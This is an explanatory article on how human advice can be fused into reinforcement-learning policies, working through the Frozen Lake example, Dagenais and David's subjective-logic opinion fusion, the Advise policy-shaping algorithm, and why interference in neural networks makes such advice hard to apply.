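# Guiding deep reinforcement learning with human advice: how advice enters a neural-network policy, and what limited explainability prevents

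## Reinforcement learning, policies and kinds of advice

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called the agent, learns by trial and error how to act. It tries actions, receives a numerical reward for some of them, and gradually learns to choose the actions that bring more reward. The agent doesn't need examples of correct behaviour, but learning can be very slow. Zhang, Torabi and colleagues (2019) note in *Leveraging Human Guidance for Deep Reinforcement Learning Tasks* that an agent may need millions of training samples to learn to play one video game well. One remedy is advice from a person who knows something about the task, which leaves the agent less to discover for itself.

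The idea goes back at least to 1959, when John McCarthy described a program called the "Advice Taker". Advice is easiest to give when the agent stores what it has learned in a table, because the advice can go straight into the relevant entry. Deep reinforcement learning replaces the table with a neural network, which makes it much harder to tell what the agent has taken from the advice.

### The Frozen Lake

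A small example from *Opinion-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (Dagenais and David, 2024) is enough to introduce the basic concepts. A self-driving car has to cross a frozen lake, represented as a four-by-four grid with cells labelled [row, column]. It starts in the top left corner, [0,0], and its goal is the bottom right corner, [3,3]. Some of the other cells are holes.

The cell the car occupies is the *state*. In every state the agent has four *actions*: left, down, right and up. If the car drives against the edge of the lake, it stays where it is. Reaching the goal gives a *reward* of 1, and everything else gives 0, including falling into a hole. An attempt, called an *episode*, ends when the car reaches the goal or falls into a hole.

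The agent tries to maximise the *return*, the sum of the rewards still to come:

G_t = R_{t+1} + γR_{t+2} + γ²R_{t+3} + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and makes later rewards count for less. Dagenais and David set it to 1, so on the lake the return is 1 if the car eventually reaches the goal and 0 if it does not.

A *policy*, written π(a|s), gives the probability that the agent takes action a in state s. Before training, each of the four moves has probability 0.25 in every state. A *value function* gives the expected return under a policy, either from a state, v(s), or from taking an action in that state, q(s,a). On the lake, with γ at 1, v(s) is the probability of reaching the goal from s. In cell [2,2], moving right leads into a hole, so q([2,2], right) is 0 under any policy. Moving down leads to [3,2], which is next to the goal, so q([2,2], down) equals v([3,2]).

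Rewards this sparse make learning hard. Dagenais and David enlarged the lake to twelve by twelve cells for their experiments, with holes in a fifth of the cells. An agent that moved at random collected an average total reward of 0.1 per run of 10,000 episodes, or three successes in 300,000 episodes across the 30 runs.

### What the agent learns, and where it is stored

An agent can learn values, from which it then derives its choices, or it can learn the policy itself. In either case, the result can be stored in a table or a network. People often confuse what an agent learns with how the result is stored.

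Q-learning is the standard example of a *value-based* method. The agent keeps an estimate Q(s,a) for each state and action, and after each move from s to s' it makes the correction

Q(s,a) ← Q(s,a) + α[r + γ max Q(s',a') − Q(s,a)],

where r is the reward just received, α is a learning rate and the maximum runs over the actions a' available in s'. Suppose that all the estimates start at 0, α is 0.5 and γ is 1. The first time the car moves right from [3,2] and reaches the goal, the estimate for that move rises to 0.5. The next time it moves down from [2,2] into [3,2] it receives no reward, and yet the estimate for that move rises to 0.25, because a promising state lies at the end of it. In this way value spreads backwards from the goal. To act, the agent usually picks the action with the highest estimate, with an occasional random move so that it goes on exploring.

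A *policy-based* method adjusts the policy directly, without learning values. In the simplest version, the agent keeps a numerical preference w(s,a) for each action in each state and converts the preferences into probabilities with the softmax function, π(a|s) = e^{w(s,a)} / Σ_b e^{w(s,b)}. After an episode, the REINFORCE algorithm raises the preferences for the actions taken, in proportion to the return that followed. Suppose all four moves in a cell have probability 0.25 and the learning rate is 0.9, the value Dagenais and David use. One successful episode through that cell adds 0.675 to the preference for the move the car made and subtracts 0.225 from each of the others, which raises the probability of that move to about 0.45. With these rewards, an episode that ends in a hole has a return of 0 and changes no preferences. The agent therefore learns nothing from the fall, and a person who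 can point out the holes can help it a lot.

Either method can use a table or a network. On the small lake a table has 16 × 4 = 64 entries, and on the large one 576. A table cannot be used when the state is something like the picture on a video screen, because there are too many possible pictures. A network takes the state as input and computes the values or probabilities using connection weights that all states share.

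| | Table | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| **Values** | Q-learning on the Frozen Lake: one estimate for each cell and move | Deep Q-Network: a network computes the estimates, for example from the screen of an Atari game |
| **Policy** | Discrete policy gradient: one preference for each cell and move | Deep policy gradient: a network computes the probability of each action |

The names in the bottom row come from Dagenais and David, whose experiments all use *discrete policy gradient*. Their agent is policy-based ("policy gradient") and tabular ("discrete"), meaning that it learns a policy and stores the preferences in a look-up table. The rows are not entirely separate, because *actor-critic* methods learn both a policy (the actor) and a value function (the critic) that evaluates the actor's choices.

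Dagenais and David chose a policy-based method because it represents the policy explicitly, which lets them see directly what advice does to it. They can see this at least as much because the policy is stored in a table. A policy network is also explicit in the sense that anyone can input a state and read four probabilities, but the network computes those probabilities from its weights, and no single stored number corresponds to "moving right in [2,2]".

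### Kinds of advice

In the literature, "advice" can mean anything from a hint to a full performance of the task. *Reinforcement learning with human advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) limits the term to signals that a teacher can communicate without carrying out the task. This excludes demonstration, where a person drives the car across the lake and the agent records which action went with which state. The difference is partly about control, since an agent told to "go down" may still go right, whereas a person holding the joystick decides what happens. Najar and Chetouani admit that the joystick is a borderline case because its commands amount to a continuous stream of instructions. *Guidance* is a wider term that covers the whole process of giving advice and having the agent use it, as well as demonstrations and moments when a person takes over.

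Giving advice takes less skill than demonstrating a task, because a trainer can judge an agent's performance without being good at the task. Zhang and colleagues cite an experiment with Deep TAMER, a system that learns from a trainer's ongoing judgments, in which the agent ended up playing better than the people who had trained it.

*Evaluative feedback* is a judgement on something the agent has just done, such as a number between −1 and 1, a button press, or the word "right" or "wrong". It is easy to give, but it does not tell the agent what it should have done instead, so the agent must keep trying until it finds the right action. Experiments by Andrea Thomaz and Cynthia Breazeal found that people who can give only evaluative feedback start using it to hint at future actions as well. A learning rule that treats every signal as a judgement on past actions will misinterpret these hints. *Corrective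 feedback* avoids part of the problem by naming the better action.

*Instructions* tell the agent what to do next. "Go down now" applies to one moment, and the agent works out from its current state what the words refer to. *General rules* state the conditions under which they apply, as in "if there is a hole to the right, do not move right". A person can write them before training starts, but has to know the task and what the agent can sense well enough to state the condition. This gives the person control over generalisation, because the rule specifies where it applies. After a bare "go down" in [2,2], the agent has to infer whether the same advice holds in similar cells. An agent with a tabular policy can apply the advice only in [2,2], whereas a neural network generalises to other cells even when this is unintended.

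To express a *preference*, a person watches two clips of the agent's behaviour, each a second or two long, and says which is better. The agent learns a reward function that fits these answers. Zhang and colleagues report that this can work with human judgements on as little as 1% of the agent's actions. They treat preferences as a separate kind of guidance, whereas Najar and Chetouani count them as evaluative feedback.

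The advice in Dagenais and David doesn't fit neatly into any of these kinds. Before training begins, the advisor rates cells on a five-point scale from −2 to +2, as in "[1,1], −2", without specifying an action. The method then finds the moves that lead into each rated cell and fuses the rating, discounted for the advisor's uncertainty, into the table entries for those moves.

### Four points of entry

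Najar and Chetouani also sort methods by where the advice enters the agent. Learning runs from the reward to a value function (if the agent has one), then to a policy, and then to a decision. Advice can enter at any of these stages. An advisor might, for example, want to tell the car not to move right in [2,2].

- **Reward.** The agent receives an extra reward of, say, −1 whenever it makes that move, on top of whatever the environment gives. This is *reward shaping*. Because the penalty becomes part of the return, it also lowers the value of earlier moves that led to [2,2].
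- **Value.** The advice lowers the estimate Q([2,2], right) directly, as information about that one action, and the agent does not treat it as a reward to pass back to earlier moves.
- **Policy.** The advice reduces the probability π(right|[2,2]). In one version of this *policy shaping*, the system estimates from the feedback which policy the teacher has in mind, and multiplies its probabilities by the agent's own.
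- **Decision.** The system blocks the move at the moment of choice and changes nothing that the agent has stored. The agent learns only from what happens after it does something else.

Authors do not apply these labels consistently. For instance, Zhang and colleagues describe reward shaping as treating feedback either as a reward or as a value function, but Najar and Chetouani would put these two uses under separate labels, the first two entries.

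Which of the four an agent has depends on what it learns. A pure policy-gradient agent, for example, has no value function to adjust. What an adjustment involves depends on how the agent stores what it has learned. In a table, "lower Q([2,2], right)" means overwriting one number. In a network, it can only mean changing weights until the output for [2,2] falls, and those weights also affect the outputs for every other state. RATLE, which Richard Maclin and Jude Shavlik published in 1996, showed that advice can be put into a network by building if-then rules into one that computed Q-values, but it is uncertain whether anyone can do this soundly.

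### The conjecture about explainability

Dagenais and David raise that doubt in a list of open challenges at the end of their paper, where they write that the lack of explainability in deep reinforcement learning "might hinder the development of a sound guiding framework". They neither test this conjecture nor explain how the hindrance would work. Their follow-up, *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance* (Dagenais and David, 2025), does not take it further. It again uses only discrete policy gradient and leaves other kinds of reinforcement learning to future work.

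The conjecture is plausible, and others have made stronger claims in the same direction. Retzlaff, Das and colleagues (2024) argue in *Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* that explainability is critical for real-world reinforcement learning. One use they give for it during training is showing how the expert's guidance has affected the model. But their paper is a position paper as well as a survey, and being hard to read is not the only way a network differs from a table. Finding out how much of the trouble comes from poor explainability first requires defining what an explanation is and what would make guidance sound.

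An *explanation* is an account of why a policy chose an action, produced by some method or by the agent itself. Xiao, Wang and colleagues, in *Implementation of Human-AI Interaction in Reinforcement Learning*, distinguish two ways of getting one. Some models, such as small decision trees, are simple enough for a person to follow directly. For deep networks, engineers mostly rely on *post-hoc* methods, which construct an account after the decision, such as a heatmap of the parts of the input that mattered most. Even a table gives only a partial explanation. An entry of 0.05 for moving right in [2,2] shows that the agent avoids the move, but a reader can't tell whether advice or experience is the reason unless someone kept a copy of the table from before the advice.

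A *faithful* explanation matches what caused the action. Suppose a heatmap highlights the hole to the right of [2,2], and the advisor concludes that the network has learned to avoid holes. The network may have learned only never to move right in that column. One check is to delete the hole from the input and see whether the choice changes. Retzlaff and colleagues list the deletion of single features as a test of "fidelity". They treat relevance to the task separately and would measure it by asking users. The two can differ, since an advisor may find an explanation helpful and still be misled by it.

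Dagenais and David mostly use "sound" for the mathematics with which they combine opinions, and do not spell out what it would require of a network. Six conditions can stand in for a definition:

1. **Defined meaning.** The advice stands for something exact, such as "this action is wrong in this state", and the advisor and the learning rule take it the same way.
2. **Known place of entry.** The designer can say which quantity the advice changes, whether a reward, a value, a probability or a single decision.
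3. **Justified weight.** How far the advice overrides the agent's own learning depends on how reliable each of them is.
4. **Lasting effect.** The advice goes on influencing behaviour until evidence counts against it, and unrelated training does not wipe it out.
5. **Limited side effects.** Behaviour changes where the advice applies and stays as it was elsewhere.
6. **Inspectable effect.** A person can find out what the advice changed.

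These criteria are a working test made for this reference, not an established standard. Only the sixth is explicitly about explainability. Even if someone understood every weight in a network, it could fail the fifth through interference, where training on one state changes behaviour in another.

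## Fusing advice into a policy stored as a table

If an agent keeps its policy in a table, a designer can look up the entries a piece of advice concerns and do arithmetic on them. Dagenais and David do this in four steps: the advisor rates a cell, a formula turns the rating into an opinion, a fusion rule combines the opinion with the table entries, and the results go back into the table as probabilities. A reader can work through the whole procedure with a pocket calculator, which makes it a useful comparison for methods that work on networks.

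### From a rating to an opinion

"Opinion" is a technical term from subjective logic, an extension of probabilistic logic developed by Audun Jøsang. An opinion about a yes-or-no statement consists of four numbers: belief b, disbelief d, uncertainty u and a base rate a, which is the probability to assume when there is no evidence either way. Belief, disbelief and uncertainty add up to 1. An opinion converts into an ordinary probability by the formula

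P = b + a·u.

The extra numbers distinguish two advisors whom ordinary probability would treat the same. One has studied a cell and thinks the chances are even, and the other has never seen it, but both would have to answer 0.5. In subjective logic, the informed advisor has b = d = 0.5 and u = 0, while the ignorant one has b = d = 0 and u = 1. Dagenais and David argue that an agent needs to know which advisor it has in order to weight the advice properly.

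On the lake, the statement in question is "action a is beneficial in state s". The base rate is one divided by the number of actions, so 0.25. People find it hard to put a figure on their own uncertainty, and so the method calculates u from a distance:

u = (δ / δ_max) · u_max,

where δ is the distance between the advisor and the cell, δ_max is the largest possible distance and u_max is the highest uncertainty allowed. Suppose the advisor stands in the bottom left corner of the small lake, [3,0], and u_max is 1. Counting steps along rows and columns, the hole at [1,1] is three steps away out of a possible six, which gives u = 0.5. The hole at [1,3] is five steps away, which gives 0.83. The top right corner has u = 1, so anything this advisor says about it counts for nothing. The distance need not be spatial. It could also measure how far a question lies from the advisor's field of expertise.

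The rating then decides how to divide the remaining 1 − u between belief and disbelief. If the rating is number j on a scale of n points, counted from the bottom,

b = (j − 1)/(n − 1) · (1 − u) and d = (n − j)/(n − 1) · (1 − u).

The advisor's rating determines how the weight left after uncertainty, 1 − u, is split between belief (b) and disbelief (d). A rating of −2 puts all of it into disbelief, and +2 puts all of it into belief. A rating of +1 puts three quarters into belief, so when u = 0.2, b = 0.6 and d = 0.2. When the advisor in the corner rates the hole at [1,1] as −2, the opinion (b, d, u, a) is (0, 0.5, 0.5, 0.25).

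### Fusing the opinion with the table

The method must also convert the table's probabilities to opinions before it can fuse them with the advice. A probability p becomes (p, 1 − p, 0, p), so an untrained entry of 0.25 becomes (0.25, 0.75, 0, 0.25). The third value, uncertainty, is zero, which is strange for an agent that has not yet made a move, and this affects the fusion arithmetic.

Next, the method finds the entries to change, which are those for the four moves that lead into [1,1]: down from [0,1], right from [1,0], left from [1,2] and up from [2,1]. To find them, the designer has to know where each move leads. This is easy with a map of the lake, but an agent that learns by trial and error does not otherwise need this knowledge.

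For the fusion itself Dagenais and David use an operator called *belief constraint fusion*. Jøsang recommends it for parties who have made up their minds and will not compromise. With subscript 1 for the advice and 2 for the policy, it first measures how far the two agree and disagree:

Harmony = b₁u₂ + b₂u₁ + b₁b₂

Conflict = b₁d₂ + b₂d₁

The fused opinion is then

b = Harmony / (1 − Conflict), u = u₁u₂ / (1 − Conflict), d = 1 − b − u.

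For the hole at [1,1], harmony and conflict are both 0.125, so the fused belief is 0.125/0.875 = 0.143. The policy had no uncertainty, so the fused uncertainty is 0 and the probability is also 0.143. The row for [0,1] now sums to 0.893 instead of 1. Dividing each entry by 0.893 gives 0.16 for the move into the hole and 0.28 for each of the other three moves.

Positive advice works the same way. The goal at [3,3] is also three steps from the advisor, and a rating of +2 gives the opinion (0.5, 0, 0.5, 0.25). Harmony is 0.25 and conflict is 0.375, so the entry for moving right from [3,2] rises from 0.25 to 0.40. Normalising reduces this entry to 0.348 and the other three moves to 0.217 each.

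### A shorter form of the same rule

Because the policy always enters with u = 0, the formulas collapse into something much simpler. Dagenais and David do not give this short form, but it follows from their equations. Write p for the table entry and drop the subscripts from the advice. Harmony becomes p(b + u). Since b + d + u = 1, the term 1 − Conflict becomes p(b + u) + (1 − p)(d + u). The fused entry p′ is the first expression divided by the second, which means that

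p′/(1 − p′) = p/(1 − p) · (b + u)/(d + u).

Before normalisation, then, fusion multiplies the odds of the entry by a single factor, (b + u)/(d + u). For the hole at [1,1] the factor is 0.5/1 = 0.5. The odds go from 1/3 to 1/6, which is a probability of 1/7, or 0.143 as before. The factor depends on the rating and the uncertainty as follows:

| Rating | u = 0 | u = 0.2 | u = 0.5 | u = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
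| **−2** | 0 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 |
| **−1** | 0.33 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.89 |
| **0** | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **+1** | 3 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.12 |
| **+2** | infinite | 5 | 2 | 1.25 |

Under Dagenais and David's formulas, advice raises an entry when belief exceeds disbelief. The base rate doesn't appear in the factor, although they describe advice as positive when belief exceeds the base rate and negative when it falls short. For example, a rating of +1 at u = 0.8 has a belief of 0.15, below the base rate of 0.25, yet it raises the entry.

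The short form also shows that the policy loses the distinction that motivated the use of subjective logic. The informed advisor who thinks the chances are even has a factor of 0.5/0.5 = 1, and the advisor who knows nothing has a factor of 1/1 = 1, so their advice has the same effect on the policy. Every opinion has the same effect as a fully certain opinion with probability (b + u)/(1 + u). Subjective logic is still a convenient way to turn a rating and a distance into a strength of advice, but uncertainty can have a separate effect only if the policy represents uncertainty too.

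With several advisors, the factors multiply. Two people who each rate [1,1] as −2 at u = 0.5 produce a factor of 0.25, and the entry falls to 0.077 before normalising. Multiplying is reasonable if they looked at the lake independently, but if one repeated the other, the agent counts the same information twice.

To illustrate u = 0.8, Dagenais and David calculate the probabilities that an advisor can express at that level. They give 0.6 and 0.4 for the opinions (0.2, 0, 0.8, 0.25) and (0, 0.2, 0.8, 0.25), but their own formula, P = b + a·u, gives 0.4 and 0.2. Their figures would need a base rate of 0.5 rather than 0.25. They also mistakenly assign the opinion with belief and no disbelief to the disadvantageous state. Neither pair of probabilities ends up in the policy, where the strongest possible ratings at u = 0.8 move an entry of 0.25 to about 0.22 or 0.28 after normalising.

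### When certain advice is wrong

At the other extreme, a rating of −2 with u = 0 has a factor of 0 and sets the entry to zero. Normalising cannot bring it back. (The softmax function never produces an exact zero from finite preferences, so a program that stores preferences has to use a very low number instead, but the agent will behave in much the same way.)

This is what the agent needs if the cell really is a hole. But suppose the advisor misreads the map and gives [3,2] a −2 with complete certainty. The goal has only two neighbours, [3,2] and [2,3], and [2,3] is a hole, so every successful route runs through [3,2]. The agent will never enter that cell, so it will never reach the goal. Every episode then has a return of 0, so the learning rule changes no preferences and the mistake is never corrected. At u = 0.2, the agent can recover from the same mistake because the move down from [2,2]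 keeps a probability of 0.077 after normalising. Once the agent has reached the goal that way a few times, its experience outweighs the advice.

An agent can recover from a mistaken recommendation more easily than from a mistaken warning. A +2 given with complete certainty raises an entry to 1, but the other three entries in the row stay at 0.25 each, so normalising lowers the probability of the recommended move to 0.57.

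### What the experiments measured

Dagenais and David tested the method on one map, the large lake, with 30 runs of 10,000 episodes for each setting. Reaching the goal earns a reward of 1, so the total reward of a run is the number of successful episodes. An agent without advice averaged 607 successful episodes per run.

Some advice came from an *oracle*, a program with full knowledge of the map. It rated the goal +2 and every hole −2, and gave the remaining cells +1, 0 or −1 according to how many holes they bordered. A shorter version of its advice covered only the goal and the 27 holes, about 20% of the cells. Other advice came from a person who rated either 10% of the cells (about 14) or 5% (about 7). The experimenters set u themselves, from 0 to 0.8 in steps of 0.2. They fused all the advice into the policy once, before the first episode.

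In the 2025 follow-up, Dagenais and David applied the method to model-driven engineering, where engineers describe a system as a formal model and change it by applying rules called *model transformations*. The aim is to learn useful sequences of these rules. The test problem was again a lake of 12 by 12 cells, now represented as a model with one transformation rule for each of the four moves. Episodes now lasted at most 100 steps, and the unadvised agent averaged 698. The table below gives the 2024 result, then the 2025 result.

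| u | Oracle, all cells | Oracle, holes and goal | Person, 10% of cells | Person, 5% of cells |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **0** | 9,386 / 9,900 | 9,444 / 9,915 | 8,908 / 9,768 | 7,576 / 8,051 |
| **0.2** | 8,511 / 9,686 | 7,835 / 8,949 | 8,607 / 8,538 | 4,657 / 5,288 |
| **0.4** | 7,477 / 7,974 | 4,218 / 5,216 | 4,727 / 6,121 | 1,718 / 2,135 |
| **0.6** | 2,752 / 5,094 | 2,089 / 2,178 | 2,738 / 3,489 | 1,360 / 2,247 |
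| **0.8** | 1,454 / 1,502 | 878 / 524 | 1,908 / 1,126 | 629 / 1,109 |

Advice that is nearly certain helps greatly, even when it covers only a few cells. Seven ratings with u = 0 raised the average from 607 without advice to 7,576. In the same study, seven ratings with u = 0.8 raised it only to 629.

The upper rows are much more reliable than the lower ones. In the 2025 study, Dagenais and David's significance tests showed that advised agents clearly beat the unadvised agent up to u = 0.4. From 0.6 upwards, the differences were not statistically significant, even though one of the averages was 5,094 against 698. With 30 runs per setting, results must have varied hugely from run to run, probably because some agents found the goal early and others hardly at all. This also casts doubt on the 2024 claim that a person with a few ratings can outdo the oracle. At u = 0.2 the person led by only about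 1% (8,607 to 8,511), and in 2025 the oracle led.

A bigger limitation is that the advice was accurate, so nobody tested whether u protects the agent from advice that may be wrong, which is its purpose. The human advisors marked holes and goals just as the oracle did, and the experimenters chose the value of u afterwards. A higher u could therefore only weaken good advice, and as expected, results generally get worse as u rises. The one exception is a small rise in 2025, from 2,135 to 2,247, with a person rating 5% of the cells.

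The advisors also seem to have been the researchers. Dagenais and David write in their discussion of validity that "the authors experimented with advising strategies", and in the 2025 paper they state outright that one author acted as the advisor. They tried other map layouts informally and saw the same trends.

David and Dagenais (2026) extended the work again in *Foundations for Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, a preprint posted in July. It adds experiments in which both researchers advise the agent from different corners of the lake and u grows with distance. Advisors at the start and the goal, each rating 10% of the cells, brought the average to 8,078, while advisors in the other two corners reached 5,429 with the same number of ratings. Good knowledge of the area around the start and the goal apparently helped more than even coverage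 of the route.

David and Dagenais also examine the one setting in which advice did worse than none, the oracle's ratings of holes and goal at u = 0.8. The advised agent collected reward earlier, but it stalled after about 4,500 episodes and finished behind the unadvised agent. They conclude that very uncertain advice may help at first and hinder later. This is possible, but the gap between 524 and 698 is in the range where their own tests found no significant difference.

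David and Dagenais also compare ways to represent uncertainty and rank subjective logic above the older Dempster-Shafer theory, partly because it offers a wider choice of fusion operators. For yes-or-no statements, however, belief constraint fusion uses the same formulas as Dempster's rule for combining evidence, so the experiments do not use that wider choice.

Like the two earlier papers, the manuscript uses discrete policy gradient with a look-up table, so none of this work tests a policy network.

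### Advise: multiplying two policies

*Policy Shaping* (Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, 2013) had earlier derived a very similar rule in a different way. In its algorithm, Advise, a teacher watches the agent and labels some of its actions "right" or "wrong". Advise treats these labels as evidence about which action is best, whereas many previous systems converted them into rewards such as +1 and −1.

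The algorithm assumes that each label is correct with probability C, and that each state has exactly one best action. For every state and action it counts the "right" labels and subtracts the "wrong" ones, which gives a number Δ(s,a). By Bayes' rule, the probability that a is the best action in s is then proportional to

C^Δ(s,a) · (1 − C)^ΣΔ(s,j),

where the sum runs over all the other actions j. These probabilities form the *feedback policy*, π_F. Dividing out what all the actions have in common leaves (C/(1 − C))^Δ(s,a), so that each net "right" label multiplies the weight of an action by C/(1 − C). With C = 0.8 that is a factor of 4.

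To choose an action, the agent multiplies the feedback policy by the policy it has learned from rewards, π_R, and normalises the product:

π ∝ π_R · π_F

This is the correct way to combine two sources of information if they are independent. Suppose the car is in [2,2] before any training, and the teacher labels a move to the right "wrong", with C = 0.8. The four weights are then 1 for moving right and 4 for each of the other moves, so the probability of moving right falls from 0.25 to 1/13, or 0.077. If the agent had already learned from rewards to move right with probability 0.9, the same label would only lower it to 0.69.

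Opinion fusion with a factor of 1/4, which corresponds to a rating of −2 at u = 0.25, also takes an untrained entry to 0.077. But it treats each entry as a separate yes-or-no question and then rescales the row to add up to 1, which raises the entry to 0.093. Advise avoids this increase because it compares all the actions in a state from the start.

The learned policy comes from Bayesian Q-learning, which keeps a probability distribution for each Q(s,a) instead of a single estimate. The agent samples from these distributions to estimate how likely each action is to be the best. An action it has hardly tried has a wide distribution, so the agent's inexperience affects the balance between experience and feedback. The distributions narrow too quickly, which distorts this balance, so Griffith and colleagues added a parameter to compensate and tuned it by hand.

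They compared Advise with reward shaping and two other methods that first turn a label into a number. *Action biasing* adds the number to the value estimates when the agent chooses an action, and *control sharing* sometimes chooses the action from the feedback alone. The tests used small versions of Pac-Man and Frogger and a simulated teacher. A score of 0 means no improvement over learning without feedback, and a negative score means the agent did worse. When the teacher labelled every action correctly, Advise scored 0.77 in Pac-Man, against 0.58 for action biasing, 0.54 for reward shaping and 0.34 for control sharing. When only 55% of the labels were correct, Advise scored −0.01 and the others −0.33, −0.47 and −2.87. But with half of the actions labelled and 80% of the labels correct, action biasing scored 0.25 in Pac-Man and Advise 0.13.

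The comparison is somewhat unfair to the other three methods, because Griffith and colleagues tuned them for perfect feedback and kept those settings when the feedback got worse. They argue that needing to be retuned is itself the weakness. The best size for a feedback reward depends on both the game and the teacher, while C depends only on the teacher. On a larger version of Frogger with 33,360 states, using the same settings, Advise worked about as well as before and the other three had almost no effect.

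Advise needs an estimate of C. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 made the agent almost ignore its teacher. An overestimate helped slightly in these games, but Griffith and colleagues warn that it can lead to a worse policy, especially when feedback is rare. They did not test Advise with human teachers in these experiments. They also ensured that each state had only one best action by attaching a small penalty to any others.

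Advise also depends on a table, because it counts labels separately for every state and action. In *Policy Shaping in Continuous State Spaces*, Wei, Kessler Faulkner and Thomaz later replaced the counts with a neural network that learns to generalise from the feedback, and tested this in simulation.

### The table and the six conditions

Storing the policy in a table meets two of the conditions for sound guidance almost automatically: we know where the advice enters, and its side effects are limited. David and Dagenais give the first as their reason for using a look-up table. Rating a hole [1,1] changes four entries through fusion and another twelve through normalising, all in the rows for the four states next to the hole. The other 48 of the 64 entries do not change. Because the changes are so local, advice about one hole does not help the agent with another, and on the large lake the oracle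 had to mark all 27 holes individually.

At first, the effect of the advice is easy to inspect by comparing the table before and after fusion. Once training begins, the agent updates the same entries from experience, and the two influences mix. Even without a neural network, a policy can be readable without showing which part of it came from the advisor. Advise avoids this by keeping the labels in a separate table for as long as the agent runs.

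Training in one cell of the table also cannot overwrite advice about another. Evidence from the cell itself can and should correct the advice. The exception is a −2 given with full certainty, which prevents the agent from ever collecting the evidence that could correct it.

Storing the policy as a table does not help meet the remaining two conditions. One is that the advice should have a defined meaning. In Advise, "right" means that the action was the best one available. In opinion fusion, the meaning changes. The advisor rates a cell, but the method treats the rating as a statement about the moves that lead there, then fuses it with the probability of choosing those moves. This makes no practical difference for a hole. But the oracle also gave −1 to safe cells that bordered more than one hole, and where the only route to the goal runs between holes, such a rating discourages moves that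 the agent has to make. This may be why the oracle did slightly better at u = 0 when it rated only the holes and the goal, although the differences are tiny.

The weight of the advice should also be justified. In opinion fusion, u measures distance, and nobody has checked whether advisors make more mistakes about cells that are further away. Dagenais and David cite a system by Guo and colleagues that instead uses subjective logic to track how much the agent can trust each trainer, and updates that trust with use. One could at least measure the C in Advise by checking a sample of a teacher's labels, though a single value for all states ignores that people know some parts of a task better than others. Opinion fusion also assigns the agent's policy an uncertainty of 0 whether it has trained for 10,000 episodes or none. These gaps lie in how the methods interpret and weigh advice, so they would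 remain if a neural network supplied the probabilities to the same formulas.

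## Why a neural network has no entry to edit

On the small lake, advice about the hole at [1,1] changed 16 table entries and left the other 48 unchanged. A policy network has no such separate entries, because it computes the probabilities for every cell from the same weights.

### How an update in one state reaches another

Let f(s) be one output of the network, such as its preference for moving right in state s, and let θ stand for all the weights. The gradient ∇f(s) lists how fast f(s) rises as each weight increases. To raise f(s), a learning algorithm moves the weights a small step of size η along this gradient:

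Δθ = η ∇f(s)

The same step also changes the output in any other state s′. To find out by how much, multiply the change in each weight by the sensitivity of f(s′) to that weight, and add up the results:

Δf(s′) ≈ ∇f(s′) · Δθ = η ∇f(s) · ∇f(s′)

The side effect is therefore proportional to the inner product of the two gradients, which *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning* (2020) calls "function interference". The formula is a first-order approximation, accurate for small steps. In a table, each entry is its own weight, so its gradient has a 1 in that position and 0 everywhere else. The inner product of the gradients for any two different entries is therefore zero.

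A policy with only two weights shows the difference. Suppose it describes state A by the features (1, 0) and state B by (0.8, 0.6), and calculates the preference for "right" by multiplying each feature by its weight and summing. Both weights start at 0, and the only other action, "left", has a fixed preference of 0. An advisor recommends "right" in A, and the learning rule raises the preference there by 1 by adding 1 to the first weight. This also raises the preference in B by 0.8. The probability of "right" rises from 0.50 to 0.73 in A, as intended, but also from 0.50 to 0.69 in B, even if moving right there is fatal.

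If "right" is also the best action in B, the agent has learned something useful there without extra training. This is a major reason for using a network. *Towards a practical measure of interference for reinforcement learning* (2020) defines interference relative to an objective, so the same spread counts as interference if it worsens performance and as generalisation if it improves it.

A designer who knows about B can protect it by adding 1 to the first weight and subtracting 1.33 from the second, which still raises the preference in A by 1 but leaves the preference in B unchanged. But in a third state, C, with features (0, 1), the preference falls by 1.33 and the probability of "right" drops to 0.21. The original update would not have changed the preference in C. A large network has many more weights to adjust, but the designer would still have to list the states that need protecting.

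Anyone can read both weights of this policy and predict every side effect, so poor explainability does not cause the side effects. *Generalization Through the Lens of Learning Dynamics* (2022) likewise points out that interference can cause instability in linear models as well as deep networks.

Liu, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring and Mitigating Interference in Reinforcement Learning*, demonstrate the problem with two unconnected rooms, each a grid of 20 by 20 cells. The agent always knows which room it is in, and should head for the bottom right corner in one and the top left in the other. They trained a Deep Q-Network (DQN) in room one for a third of the run and then moved it to room two, after which its performance on room one collapsed completely. A linear Q-learner that represented the rooms with separate features kept its performance. The linear learner also generalises between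 cells, but its gradients for the two rooms have an inner product of zero.

Liu and colleagues also propose a measure of interference based on the error in brackets in the Q-learning formula, which is the gap between an estimate and the reward plus the value of the next state. They average the squared error over a sample of past experience before and after an update, and count any increase as interference. In their experiments, high interference coincided with unstable performance. A designer can therefore detect an update's side effects on the agent's value estimates without understanding the network that produces them.

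Such effects are common in ordinary training. *The Phenomenon of Policy Churn* (2022) reports that in a typical run of DQN on Atari games, a single update changes the highest-valued action in about 10% of all states. Some of these changes may matter little, since a small update can reverse the ranking of two actions with almost equal estimates. The paper also finds that churn helps the agent explore. *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning by Reducing the Chain Effect* (2024) describes how, in agents that learn both values and a policy, unintended changes in one network bias the updates of the other, which causes further changes. Advice trained into such an agent would enter a policy that is already changing in states the updates don't target.

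### Opinion fusion with a camera

Dagenais and David say that their method also applies to complex problems with more dimensions. Suppose the car on the lake now has a camera, and a network turns each image into probabilities for the four moves. The fusion formulas still work on the output for one image, as they do on a row of the table. Other parts of the procedure do not work with a network, and explaining the network would not fully fix any of them.

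One difficulty is naming the state that the advice applies to. "[1,1], −2" identifies a cell, but the camera may show the hole in that cell in thousands of different images, depending on the light and the car's position. The car will probably never see exactly the same image twice, so an advisor needs to rate "the hole" rather than a single image, and that requires a program that recognises which images show the hole. Explaining the network could help if it revealed a part that responds to holes, but Dagenais and David give their advice before training, when the network has not yet learned to recognise anything. A separately trained hole detector could recognise these images without anyone having to understand the policy. The uncertainty u raises a similar problem because it depends on the advisor's distance from the cell, and an image does not come with a grid position.

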